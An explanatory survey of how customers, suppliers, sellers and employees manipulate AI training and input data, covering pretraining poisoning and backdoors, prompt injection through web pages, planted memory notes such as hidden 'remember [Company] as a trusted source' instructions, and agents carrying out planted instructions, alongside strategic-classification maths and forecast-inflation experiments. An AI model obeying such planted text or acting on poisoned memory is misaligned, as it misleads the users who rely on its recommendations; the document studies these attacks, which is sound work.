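# Manipulation of training and input data for private advantage: how customers, suppliers and employees do it, what it changes, and how it is detected

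## Who supplies the data, and what they gain by changing it

Manipulation of data for private advantage means changing the records that an automated system learns from, or reads when it makes a decision, so that the outcome suits whoever changed them. Factories use such systems to plan production and inspect parts. Shops and insurers use them to rank products, approve refunds, settle claims and answer questions. Most of these systems depend on data from people who care about the result. For example, a customer tells a factory how many parts it expects to need, a supplier sends test certificates with its steel, and a shopper uploads a photograph of a broken lamp. A *stakeholder* here is a customer, supplier, seller, employee or contractor who legitimately supplies data and is affected by the output. Stakeholders do not have to break into the system to manipulate its data, because the operator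 asks them to supply it.

*Training data* are the records used to set or later update a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. *Input data* are the information given to the finished system for a particular decision. *Data poisoning* means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves differently, while *input manipulation* alters the input data without changing the model. The US standards institute makes much the same distinction in its catalogue of attacks on AI, which separates the training stage from the deployment stage (NIST, 2025). Journalists and security firms often call both "poisoning".

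### Four points of entry

Data can enter a system during initial training, during later retraining, through a lookup when the system makes a decision, or through stored memory. The point of entry affects how long a manipulation lasts, because it lasts about as long as the web page, stored memory or parameters that contain it. A web page is much easier to replace than a set of parameters.

In initial training, a developer sets a model's parameters using a stock of examples. For a camera that checks castings, the stock may be a few thousand photographs that somebody has marked "sound" or "cracked". For a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, it is a large part of the public web. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) names open datasets, web scraping and third-party data vendors as the ways poisoned data can get in, and notes that its effects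 persist across deployments of the finished model.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an outsider can get text into training data by commenting on a web page. It multiplies three probabilities. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of the comments inserted (in simulation, to avoid harming live sites), 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Then 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. The overall chance is about 0.13% per page. Earlier work had found that 250 documents were enough to plant a *backdoor*, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. That is a lot to do by hand, but a script could manage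 it. Text in advertisements did not get through, because it never appears in the scraped page.

The effect of such text is hard to remove once a model has trained on it, and Graf and colleagues warn that doing so may require retraining from scratch. Later training weakens the effect but may not remove it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which planted behaviour survived later training to follow instructions and match human preferences. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one of two rival companies, such as Citroën and Renault, and then trained their models to follow instructions using clean data. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and under 15% in one eleven times its size.

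Many operators keep updating a model after its release with data collected while it is in use, such as last month's orders, refunds that staff overturned and ratings that users gave. This is the *retraining loop*. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how users could exploit it, without access to the developer's computers, by coaxing a chatbot into the answers they want and then giving those answers "thumbs up" ratings. New model versions may appear several times a day, each needing a fresh security check, according to a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*. If the stakeholder stops sending manipulated records, those already in the data lose weight as honest ones arrive.

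Some data serve only as input and never change the model's parameters. A refund system reads the claim and the order history; a chatbot runs a search and summarises the pages it finds. Those pages can contain plain falsehoods. NIST also identifies a weakness in language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. A page can therefore carry a *prompt injection*, text written so that the system treats it as an instruction. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes inventing a ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the writer in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, such a short delay suggests that the chatbots looked up the ranking rather than being trained on it.

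Answers that rely on lookup can also change from day to day. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of the trade in chatbot recommendations, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology says that an answer distorted today may be back to normal tomorrow, which makes evidence hard to collect. Taking down a manipulated page should end its effect, though perhaps not immediately. Wang Sheng of People's Daily Online tells the same newspaper that AI services first copy pages into their own store, then clean, sort and weight them, so a copy may remain after the original is gone.

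Stored memory consists of notes that an AI assistant keeps from one conversation and reads in later ones. According to Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), these notes hold preferences, project details and standing instructions, and the assistant treats a planted note as the user's own wish. The planted note stays until somebody finds and deletes it. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) adds that the note can take effect after the original context is gone, when the user is less alert.

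In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often a text planted in one task affects an AI agent's later tasks. The agent (a language model that can also act, such as by sending an email or making a payment) worked through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers put a hostile instruction in something it read during the first task. Four of the five memory systems they tested stored the text in some form in more than 97% of runs, and the fifth did so in 61%. Depending on the system, the text resurfaced in 33% to 90% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the instruction in 8% to 21% of them. When the wording was tuned to the particular memory system, the highest rate at which the agent carried out the instruction rose to 46%.

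Over sequences of up to 60 sessions, the effect of a planted note weakened in four of the five systems and held steady at around 15% of tasks in the fifth. When the memory already held about fifty harmless conversations, the rate was no higher than 5.3% in any system. But an agent that acts on a planted note may also write a new note about what it did, in which case deleting the original is not enough. Yang and colleagues found such notes in all five systems.

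### What each stakeholder controls

The table gives typical cases. The examples are illustrations, and several of the same people could fill more than one row.

| Stakeholder | Data they control | Private gain | System affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Manufacturing: demand forecasts and orders. Customer-facing: refund claims and photographs of damage. | Manufacturing: capacity held in reserve at the factory's expense. Customer-facing: money back for sound goods. | Manufacturing: production planning. Customer-facing: automated refund approval. |
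| Supplier | Manufacturing: test certificates and measurements. Customer-facing: stock levels and delivery dates sent to a retailer. | Manufacturing: payment for parts below specification. Customer-facing: orders that would have gone to a better-stocked rival. | Manufacturing: incoming quality control. Customer-facing: a shop's availability and delivery promises. |
| Seller | Manufacturing: catalogue entries for industrial parts. Customer-facing: product pages, reviews and web articles. | Both: more sales from a higher place or a recommendation. | Manufacturing: purchasing software. Customer-facing: search rankings, shopping assistants and chatbots. |
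| Employee | Manufacturing: inspection results and machine logs. Customer-facing: call notes and complaint codes. | Manufacturing: a bonus, or no blame for a bad batch. Customer-facing: a better performance score. | Manufacturing: defect and maintenance models. Customer-facing: models that route or grade service cases. |
| Data contractor | Manufacturing: labels on inspection images. Customer-facing: ratings of chatbot answers. | Both: full pay for less work. | Manufacturing: the defect detector. Customer-facing: the next version of the chatbot. |

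All of these people want the system to keep working. A seller needs the shopping assistant to keep attracting shoppers, and a contractor needs the next contract. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces* (2025) describes this incentive in a market where sellers submit gradients, which are adjustments to a model computed from their private data, and earn money each time the buyer's filter selects them. Strategic sellers there want revenue, so continued selection matters more to them than corrupting the model once. Secure hardware helps little, because it can guarantee that the broker runs the filter as promised but lets dishonest contributions through unchanged.

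### A worked example: the inflated forecast

*Forecast inflation* means reporting higher expected demand than one believes, so that a supplier or planner reserves more capacity. Suppose a factory's planning system holds a forecast F of one customer's monthly demand. Each month it moves the forecast 30% of the way towards whatever the customer reports:

F′ = F + 0.3 × (report − F)

Planners call this exponential smoothing and use it because it damps the noise in any single report. True demand is 1,000 units a month, and the forecast starts there. The customer reports 1,300 every month to be sure of never running short. The first update adds 30% of the gap between the report and the forecast, 0.3 × 300 = 90, which gives 1,090. The second adds 0.3 × 210 = 63 and gives 1,153, and the third gives 1,197. The forecast keeps rising towards 1,300 unless someone corrects it.

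If the factory builds to the forecast while the customer keeps buying 1,000 units a month, it makes 1,090 in the first month and has 90 left over. If it subtracts leftover stock before planning each run, it makes 1,063 in the second month and 1,044 in the third, and ends with 197 unsold units. If it doesn't, it makes the full forecast of 1,153 and then 1,197, and ends with 440. At a hypothetical cost of $50 a unit, the factory has nearly $10,000 tied up in unsold stock in the first case and $22,000 in the second, before storage and write-offs.

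The factory pays for units the customer forecast but didn't buy, unless the contract makes the customer buy them. The customer gets a kind of free insurance, because the units are already available if its demand jumps to 1,150 one month.

When capacity is tight, an exaggerated forecast leaves other customers short. Suppose the factory can make only 2,000 units a month and divides them between two customers in proportion to their forecasts. If one customer exaggerates its need as 1,197 units and the other honestly reports 1,000, the first gets about 1,090 units, 90 more than it needs, and the second gets about 910, which is 90 too few. The second customer might then start to exaggerate as well, an incentive studied in formal models of misreporting.

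The same formula shows how long the damage lasts. If the customer starts telling the truth after the third month, the excess of 197 shrinks by 30% a month, to 138, then 97, then 68, and takes nine months to fall below 10. With a weight smaller than 0.3, the excess would build up more slowly but also shrink more slowly. False reporting of this kind is technically data poisoning in a very small retraining loop, since each report changes the number that the system carries forward.

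### Error, sabotage and protest

A customer may report 1,300 out of optimism or out of cunning. The factory ends up with the same stock either way, and it cannot tell from the number what the customer believed. Official guidance tends to sort these cases by cause. NSA (2025), advice on AI data security that the US agency wrote with American and foreign partners, treats maliciously modified data separately from data drift, in which incoming data gradually stop resembling the data the model learned from. NIST leaves honest design flaws out of its catalogue.

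Sabotage is also deliberate, but its aim is damage rather than private gain. NIST distinguishes attacks on *availability*, which stop a system from working for others, from attacks on *integrity*, which steer its output towards what the attacker wants. Manipulation for gain is nearly always an attack on integrity. The distinction is imperfect, because a seller who plants false complaints about a rival does damage in order to profit from it.

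Protest poisoning damages AI systems for a cause. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a January 2026 project that gives website owners links to faulty code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) places such acts in the tradition of civil disobedience and workplace sabotage. By August, a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

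### Persuasion, optimization or fraud

The line between ordinary salesmanship and fraud is disputed, and those involved have reasons to keep it that way. Much of the dispute concerns *generative engine optimization* (GEO), the writing or placing of web content so that AI systems mention, cite or recommend a product. GEO ranges from publishing an accurate data sheet to inventing a test laboratory. Beijing Youth Daily reports on chatbot recommendations that turned out to rest on planted articles. In such cases, the brand can blame the agency it hired, the agency can say it only optimized content, and the platform can say it only collected what was already online.

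The test with the most support is whether the content is false. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now works in legal public relations, tells the newspaper that no other test is needed, and that this one covers flattering lies ("ranked first in the industry") as much as slander. The test is simple, but it does not cover every case. Lian observes in the same article that each planted piece may look like ordinary promotion, and that the manipulation comes from combining them. A forecast is even harder to judge this way because it is an opinion about the future, and nobody can show that it is false on the day the customer sends it.

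A test for concealment catches some manipulation that a test for falsehood misses. Microsoft found 31 companies, real businesses rather than hackers, hiding instructions such as "remember [Company] as a trusted source" behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. An instruction is neither true nor false, so the objection has to be that the user did not know about it. Chinese advertising law contains a similar idea. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association notes that it covers advertising that people cannot recognise as such.

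Breach of duty is the criterion that best fits factories. An inspector who enters measurements that were never taken has broken an obligation to the employer, and so has a contractor who labels images without looking at them, even if most of the labels are right. Whether the customer in the worked example has breached a duty depends largely on the contract. Forecasting 1,300 units is a breach if the contract requires a best estimate, but if it only describes the forecast as non-binding, many buyers would call the extra 300 units negotiation.

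### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models can show when people gain by misreporting and which rules would remove the incentive, but not how many people misreport. Laboratory games come closer, since the experimenter knows the true demand and can measure how much volunteers exaggerate for small sums. In experiments on models, researchers corrupt the data on purpose to measure how far the output moves, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory would do the same. Company records that set forecasts beside the orders that followed show the size of the gap in real trade, but the motive has to be inferred. Observation of live websites and assistants can establish that people are attempting manipulation now, though it is harder to tell how often they succeed. Case reports from courts, regulators and companies show who manipulated the data, how, and for how long, but only for schemes that were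 discovered. Tests of detection measure how many manipulated records a check catches and how many honest people it wrongly accuses.

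## Mathematical models of people who change their data

*Strategic classification* is the theory of decision rules whose subjects can change their data, at a cost, to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury is the decision-maker and publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each record. Contestant represents everyone the rule will judge. After seeing the rule, each person may change their record x to another record y at a cost c(x, y). In the paper's motivating example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody would read.

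The rule gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and each person picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2, and a rejected person changes their record if they can get an acceptable one for less than that. Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their original records. Because it moves first, it needs the rule that works best after everyone has reacted. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

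The difficulty of that search depends on how the cost of changing a record is determined. In some cases, the cost depends only on a value attached to the old record and a value attached to the new one, as with the price of extra books. The best rule is then a single cutoff on that scale, and Jury can find a good one from a modest number of examples. For arbitrary costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable unless P = NP.

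### A worked example: the supplier score

Suppose a buyer of machine parts approves suppliers that score 70 or more on a quality assessment, and that a true score of 70 really does separate good suppliers from bad ones. Approval is worth $8,000 to a supplier. Each faked point costs $1,000, perhaps for a doctored certificate. A supplier below the bar fakes if

$1,000 × (bar − true score) ≤ $8,000

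so every supplier within 8 points fakes its way in. A supplier at 62 exactly breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that people leave their data alone in a tie, but the example follows Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, who assume that they go ahead.

The buyer can foresee this and raise the passing score to 78. A supplier at 69 would now need nine faked points, which cost more than the approval is worth, so it gives up. A supplier at 70 needs eight and can just afford them. The buyer ends up with exactly the suppliers it wanted, but those that truly score 70 to 77 must now fake points to be approved. The table shows the result for 30 suppliers, one at each whole score from 60 to 89, of which 20 are good.

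| Bar | Bad suppliers approved | Bad suppliers' spending on faking | Good suppliers' spending on faking | Average per good supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 8 | $36,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 74 | 4 | $26,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| 78 | 0 | $0 | $36,000 | $1,800 |

Suppliers spend the same total on faking wherever the threshold is set, so raising it only shifts the cost from bad suppliers to good ones.

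Milli and colleagues call the last column the *social burden*, the average cost a qualified person would have to bear to get the right decision. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the naive cutoff also imposes a higher burden. The decision-maker can choose a point in between. In the example, a bar of 74 halves the errors for 28% of the burden. An organisation handing out disaster aid might well prefer such a compromise, since the people it most wants to reach may be the least able to improve their paperwork.

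The burden is also unequal. If small suppliers pay $2,000 for each faked point because they have to hire somebody to do it, their average burden with the bar at 78 is $3,600 instead of $1,800. They can afford only four faked points, so good small suppliers scoring 70 to 73 are wrongly rejected, although the same bar caused no errors when everyone faced the same cost. Milli and colleagues proved that this kind of gap in burden never shrinks as the bar rises.

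In an analysis of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. This is a second source of inequality, because a higher cutoff adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers even if a point costs everyone the same. The analysis uses real score distributions but assumes the cost of gaining a point, and the data do not show what anyone spent.

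The model gives a supplier that refuses to fake on principle an infinite cost of faking. If such a supplier truly scores 75, it competes with cheats when the bar is 70 and loses its approval when the bar is 78. A buyer that raises its bar to allow for faking therefore shuts out some of the suppliers it would most like to have. It could instead use audits to make each faked point more expensive, an approach that *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) examines.

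### Faking a feature and improving it

The example assumes that suppliers can change only their paperwork. A supplier might also reach the bar by making better parts, and then the money it spends is not wasted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can steer people towards improvement. The answer depends on how much a given amount of each kind of effort raises the score.

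Suppose the buyer's score counts certificates and the results of its own tests on sample parts. Faking a certificate point costs $1,000, while earning a test point takes real improvement, which costs $1,500. If the two count equally, a supplier below the passing score will fake certificates. If the buyer counts each test point double, improvement costs only $750 per point of score, and the supplier will improve instead. If faking raises every number the buyer sees more cheaply than improvement does, no weighting will help, and the buyer needs to measure something else. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that if some reasonable rule can induce the desired kind of effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

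Some changes are hard to class as either gaming or improvement, because a change can be real without being one the operator wants. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, contrast borrowers who take out extra credit cards with video makers who write clickbait titles. The cards make the borrower look more creditworthy and change nothing else. The titles do attract clicks, so a system that promotes the video because it predicts clicks is still accurate, but the platform may lose its reputation with advertisers.

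*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports simulations in which manipulation sometimes improved predictions, because a willingness to change one's behaviour can reveal traits that the system cannot observe directly. If good suppliers can easily raise a feature and bad ones cannot, that feature is worth keeping in the score, even if everyone knows that it counts.

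### Publishing or hiding the rule

Hardt and colleagues doubted that keeping the rule secret would be a lasting defence, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who cannot see the rule, estimate it from examples and respond to their estimate.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that a decision-maker can make many more mistakes if it hides its current rule. In their model, people arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker revises its rule as it learns from mistakes. People who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as university applicants look up last year's cutoffs. Hiding the rule can then multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people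 remember old rules. With γ at 0.9, the factor is about ten. In other conditions, the factor grows with the number of different true records that people can disguise as the same one.

The decision-maker learns more from a rejection when the rule is public, because people who cannot meet the threshold don't bother to change their data, so the records of rejected people are unaltered. When the rule is hidden, people with no chance of being accepted may change their data too, and the decision-maker no longer knows what it was originally. These bounds apply to the least favourable sequence of people, and a typical decision-maker would do better.

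Disclosing part of a decision rule may work better than publishing all of it or keeping it secret. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a decision-maker who publishes several possible rules and commits to using one of them. A firm might announce that its job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not say which. Candidates who are good at only one would have to prepare for both, and many would find that too much work. In a simulation, accuracy was 88.4% with a single published rule designed to withstand gaming, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. The simulation favoured this approach because the researchers built its population from three straight boundaries, which three rules can match neatly. In another simulation, the social burden fell at first as the number of rules grew, and then rose again.

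Hiding only the cutoff helps much less. If the buyer in the example says that the cutoff is somewhere between 70 and 78, a cautious supplier aims for 78 and fakes as much as it would if the buyer had published 78. The one gain is that the principled supplier at 75 gets in if the true cutoff is 70. But that works only as long as suppliers do not discover the cutoff. Hikri and Rosenfeld's results also all assume that people plan for the worst case, and a supplier willing to gamble would fake anyway.

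The best evidence from real people comes from an experiment in Kenya. Björkegren and colleagues gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, and offered some of them up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Telling people how the rule worked cut the accuracy of standard models by an average of 23%, but cut the accuracy of a model designed with manipulation in mind by only about 8%. Secrecy therefore protected accuracy, but largely because the standard models were easy to game.

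Disclosure also affects groups differently. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models a setting in which everyone gets a noisy hint about the rule. People who take the hint at face value can waste effort on changes that don't count, and those who find changes easiest waste the most. Among people who weigh the hint against what they already believed, the gap between groups is often smallest when disclosure is moderate.

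### When people care what the system learns

In the models so far, the rule is fixed before anyone changes their data. People who supply training data have a different reason to misreport, because they care what the system learns. The simplest learning system takes an average.

Suppose five plants of one company each report the hourly output target they would like, and head office sets a common target from the reports. The plants want 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 units, and each wants the common target to be as close as possible to its own. If head office takes the mean, honest reports give 100. The plant that wants 120 can raise the mean to 110 by reporting 170, or to 120 by reporting 220, if no other plant changes its report. The plant that wants 80 has the same reason to report a number far below 80, so the target may depend on which plant is willing to exaggerate most.

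If head office uses the median (the middle report), honest reports again give a target of 100. The last plant gains nothing by reporting 170, because the median is still 100. It can move the median only by reporting less than 100, which lowers the target further below what it wants. Similarly, the plants at 80 and 90 can only raise the target, which they want lower, and the plant at 100 already gets the target it wants. No plant can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

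An *incentive compatible* rule limits how each report can affect the result, so that no one can benefit by misreporting their data. "Incentive compatible regression learning", a 2008 paper by Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, extended this idea from choosing a single number to fitting a model.

The median encourages honest reports but loses some accuracy, because it ignores how far away the other reports are. If the last plant really needed 170, the median would still be 100. The median is also less accurate when the reports are honest measurements of one quantity, with errors that follow the usual bell curve. With many such reports, its typical error is about 25% larger than the mean's, so head office would need about 57% more reports to match the mean's accuracy.

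The median's protection also depends on each plant submitting only one report. If the last plant can enter two more reports of 120 under other names, the median of the seven reports becomes 110, the same result the plant got under the mean by reporting 170. The protection is weak where people can open extra accounts or write extra reviews.

### Distorted updates to a shared model

Companies sometimes train a model together without showing each other their data. Each company uses its own records to compute gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model, and the partners combine these gradients over many rounds. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, describe how a firm can profit by amplifying its gradients, which pulls the shared model towards its own data, or by adding noise to them to make its rivals' models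 worse.

They worked out the effect of amplification when the partners are estimating an average. If one of N firms multiplies its gradients by a, the distance between the final result and that firm's own average shrinks, in the long run, to

N / (a + N − 1)

of what it was. Applied to the five plants, with N = 5, the formula shows that the last plant could halve its distance from 120 by multiplying its gradients by six. The result would be 110, exactly as if it had reported 170 to head office. Its own squared error would fall from 400 to 100, while the average over all five plants would rise from 200 to 300.

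Besides using a median-like rule, firms that train a model together can make each partner pay for distortion. Earlier payment schemes needed a central server to collect everyone's information, and many lost some accuracy or left a surplus or deficit. A different approach added noise to hide each partner's influence, which also made the model less accurate. In Chen and Wang's scheme, the firms pay one another directly and the payments add up to zero. The gain from distorting shrinks towards zero as training goes on, the total a firm can gain stays limited however long training lasts, and the model still converges to the right answer. They tested the scheme on recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next letter in Shakespeare, but not on whether competing firms would agree to such payments.

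### Altering data in self-defence

A customer may have good reason to distrust a system's owner, since a shop's recommender could learn the customer's tastes accurately and still favour the shop's own brands. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) models a user who expects this and alters their training data to bring the biased result closer to what they want. The owner may expect the alteration in turn and discount it. Users can report anything without penalty and the owner cannot verify it, as in the forecast-sharing games that experimenters have run with volunteers.

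In the simplest version, the model is a single number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The owner wants the number that the user's true data imply, and the user wants a number higher by b. A vague report can be credible, but an exact one would not be, because the owner knows that the user would inflate it.

If b = 0.1 and the user reports "low" when the true value is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, the owner's best response is the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user whose true value is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, halfway between the two responses, and so is indifferent between the reports. Users with lower values prefer "low" and those with higher values prefer "high", so neither the users nor the owner have a reason to change. In general the dividing line is at ½ − 2b, which reaches zero when b is ¼. If the conflict is larger than that, every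 user would like to say "high", so the owner learns nothing from the report and the data have no influence.

A user can convey more information when the model has several numbers. Aryal and colleagues proved that the user keeps some influence, however large the conflict is, if the possible values are spread evenly in all directions around their average. The owner can still believe the user on questions where their interests do not clash. For example, a shopper who distrusts a shop's advice about brands has no reason to lie to it about shoe size.

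The mathematics depends only on the gap between what the two sides want. It is the same whether a shop distorts its recommendations and the customer wants accurate ones, or a lender is fair and the applicant wants a flattering loan score. Manipulation can therefore be defensive, but it is impossible to tell from the altered data alone whether it was. For example, a plant that expects head office to cut every request by 10% has to report 111 to get 100, and its report looks the same as one from a plant that wants 111.

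### How well the assumptions hold

The basic game assumes that the decision-maker knows how much a person loses by making each change. Hardt and colleagues tested how much it matters if the decision-maker gets this wrong, using 7,076 short posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site where people review places. They guessed how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. A spammer loses a lot by removing a link, because that defeats the purpose of the message, but almost nothing by adding words. The researchers then simulated spammers whose true losses differed from these guesses, without observing how any real spammer responded to the rule. Their rule still did better than a standard classifier, even when the simulated spammers changed their posts only a little.

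How hard it is for people to change their data can also be measured. Björkegren and colleagues paid people in Kenya to change particular phone habits and recorded how much those habits changed. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to manipulate than the variability of call length.

Costs that fall over time are a bigger problem. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) is about firms whose present decisions affect the later cost of gaming. In the supplier example, a buyer that relies on certificates might create a market for forged ones. If the price of a faked point drops from $1,000 to $500, a supplier can afford 16 of them, and with the bar at 78, every supplier scoring 62 or more is approved. The buyer again approves eight bad suppliers, and good suppliers scoring 70 to 77 still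 pay to fake points.

The assumption of full rationality predicts behavior poorly in experiments. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to divide ten hours of preparation among the parts of a college application, and told them exactly how much each part counted. When there were two parts of equal weight, 21 of 27 people found a best division, but only 1 of 24 did when there were four parts of unequal weight. On average, people in the four-part group gave the most important part about four hours too few. Nobody faked anything, so the experiment tested planning more than cheating. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) reports that, in experiments on hiring and medical treatment, a model that included psychological biases predicted people's changes better than the rational model did.

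Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can lose more when people game its system clumsily than when they do so with perfect rationality. This can happen if many qualified people fall just short of the threshold while unqualified people overshoot it. A supplier with a compliance department, or a seller who hires an agency, probably behaves more like the rational model predicts than a volunteer in a five-minute survey does.

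Real systems also run for more than one round. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations, and they suggest raising the acceptance threshold gradually as such knowledge spreads. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) models a decision-maker that revises its rule each round, and compares its performance with that of the best fixed rule it could have used. Simply retraining on the latest data is less reliable. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, it could perform poorly and stabilize slowly or never, so retraining alone may not correct manipulation.

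### Predictions that records could test

The clearest prediction is that reported scores will show a gap just below a cutoff and a cluster at or just above it. Among the 30 suppliers in the table, with a cutoff of 70, none reports a score from 62 to 69 and nine report exactly 70. Real records would be messier, but a buyer could still look for this pattern. The cluster should also move if the buyer changes the cutoff.

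A cluster of scores just above the bar does not prove faking, because suppliers that really improve would also stop there. Later deliveries could show which happened. If the points are fake, suppliers just above the bar should send as many bad parts as suppliers scoring in the 60s used to, and if the improvement is real they should send fewer. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of something similar to the predicted response in Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for welfare programmes. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

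A company that averages its plants' reported needs could test for exaggeration by switching to the median. If plants had been exaggerating to move the average, extreme reports should become rarer even though the plants' needs have not changed. Amplified gradients are harder to detect, because an honest partner with unusual data also sends large ones. The social burden may be the hardest to measure from records, because it depends on what good suppliers would have to spend on faking, and suppliers that fake have good reason to hide it.

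## Laboratory experiments on inflated forecasts

Forecast inflation is easier to measure in a laboratory than in trade, because the experimenter sets the true forecast and can compare it with what a volunteer reports. Volunteers usually play the *forecast-sharing game*, in which a buyer learns roughly how much it will be able to sell and sends its supplier a forecast. The supplier then builds capacity or makes stock at its own expense, and the buyer purchases only what it can sell. Economists call the buyer's message *cheap talk*, because the buyer can send any number for free and knows that the supplier cannot check it.

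### Why theory predicts that the forecast will be ignored

The prices in an experiment from *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in Supply Chains* (Özer, Zheng and Ren, 2014) give the buyer and supplier conflicting incentives. The buyer pays the supplier 100 for each unit and resells it for 140. Each unit costs the supplier 80 to make, so the supplier gains 20 on each unit it sells and loses 80 on each one it doesn't. The buyer's private forecast is between 100 and 400 units, with every value equally likely, and actual demand falls within 75 units of the forecast.

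If the supplier knew the forecast was 300, it would make 255 units. At that point the chance of selling one more unit is 80%, so the expected revenue from that unit just covers its cost. The buyer would rather have 375 units on hand, the most it could sell, because unsold stock costs the buyer nothing.

A buyer whose supplier believed every report would therefore report 400 whatever it expected to sell. A supplier that foresees this learns nothing from a report of 400. Subtracting 50 units from every report would not help, because buyers would add another 50. If any number led to more production, every buyer would send it. In equilibrium, the report has no connection with the forecast and the supplier ignores it. Even a vague report of "high" or "low" is not credible here, because buyers with low forecasts also gain from extra stock, whereas in Aryal and colleagues' model of users and recommenders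 a vague report could be credible when the conflict was small.

Both sides lose when the supplier cannot rely on the buyer's forecast. A supplier that knows only the range of possible forecasts does best by making about 159 units. If the true forecast is 300, the supplier sells them all and earns about 3,200, while the buyer earns about 6,400. If the buyer reported that forecast honestly and the supplier believed it, the supplier could expect to earn about 4,800 and the buyer about 10,100.

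### Partial trust

Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) tested this prediction in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* with volunteers acting as manufacturers, who had the private forecast, and suppliers, who built capacity. Four versions of the game, in which partners met only once, combined a high or low cost of capacity with high or low market uncertainty (the part of demand that even the manufacturer could not foresee). In other versions, the same pair played repeatedly. The supplier's screen showed possible levels of demand, their probabilities and the payoff from any capacity the supplier wanted to try.

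Manufacturers inflated their forecasts, but their reports were still informative, and suppliers used them without fully believing them. In all four versions of the experiment, suppliers built less capacity than would have been best if the reports were true. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* describes trust as a continuum from none to complete. Participants cooperated even when they had no reputation to protect.

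Behavior varied among the individual players whom Özer, Zheng and Chen chose as typical. One manufacturer, in a one-time game with costly capacity, inflated an average forecast by about 32 units. Another, who kept the same partner, added about 9. One supplier in a one-time game built 0.55 units of extra capacity for each extra unit the manufacturer reported, while a supplier with a regular partner built 0.95.

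When capacity was expensive, manufacturers inflated their forecasts by fewer units if market uncertainty was low. When capacity was cheap, uncertainty made no significant difference. Even with expensive capacity, inflation shrank proportionally less than uncertainty. In the regression for that case, a manufacturer with an average forecast initially added 29% of the range of market uncertainty when the range was wide and 60% when it was narrow. Better forecasting may therefore make exaggeration a larger share of a supplier's remaining problem.

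Most players kept to one strategy throughout. The main exception was in the version with costly capacity and low uncertainty, where some manufacturers gradually inflated their forecasts more after noticing that suppliers were building little capacity.

To explain partial honesty, Özer, Zheng and Chen assumed that lying has a psychological cost. The manufacturer chooses its report to maximise

(r − w) × E[min(D, K)] − β × φ(report − forecast)

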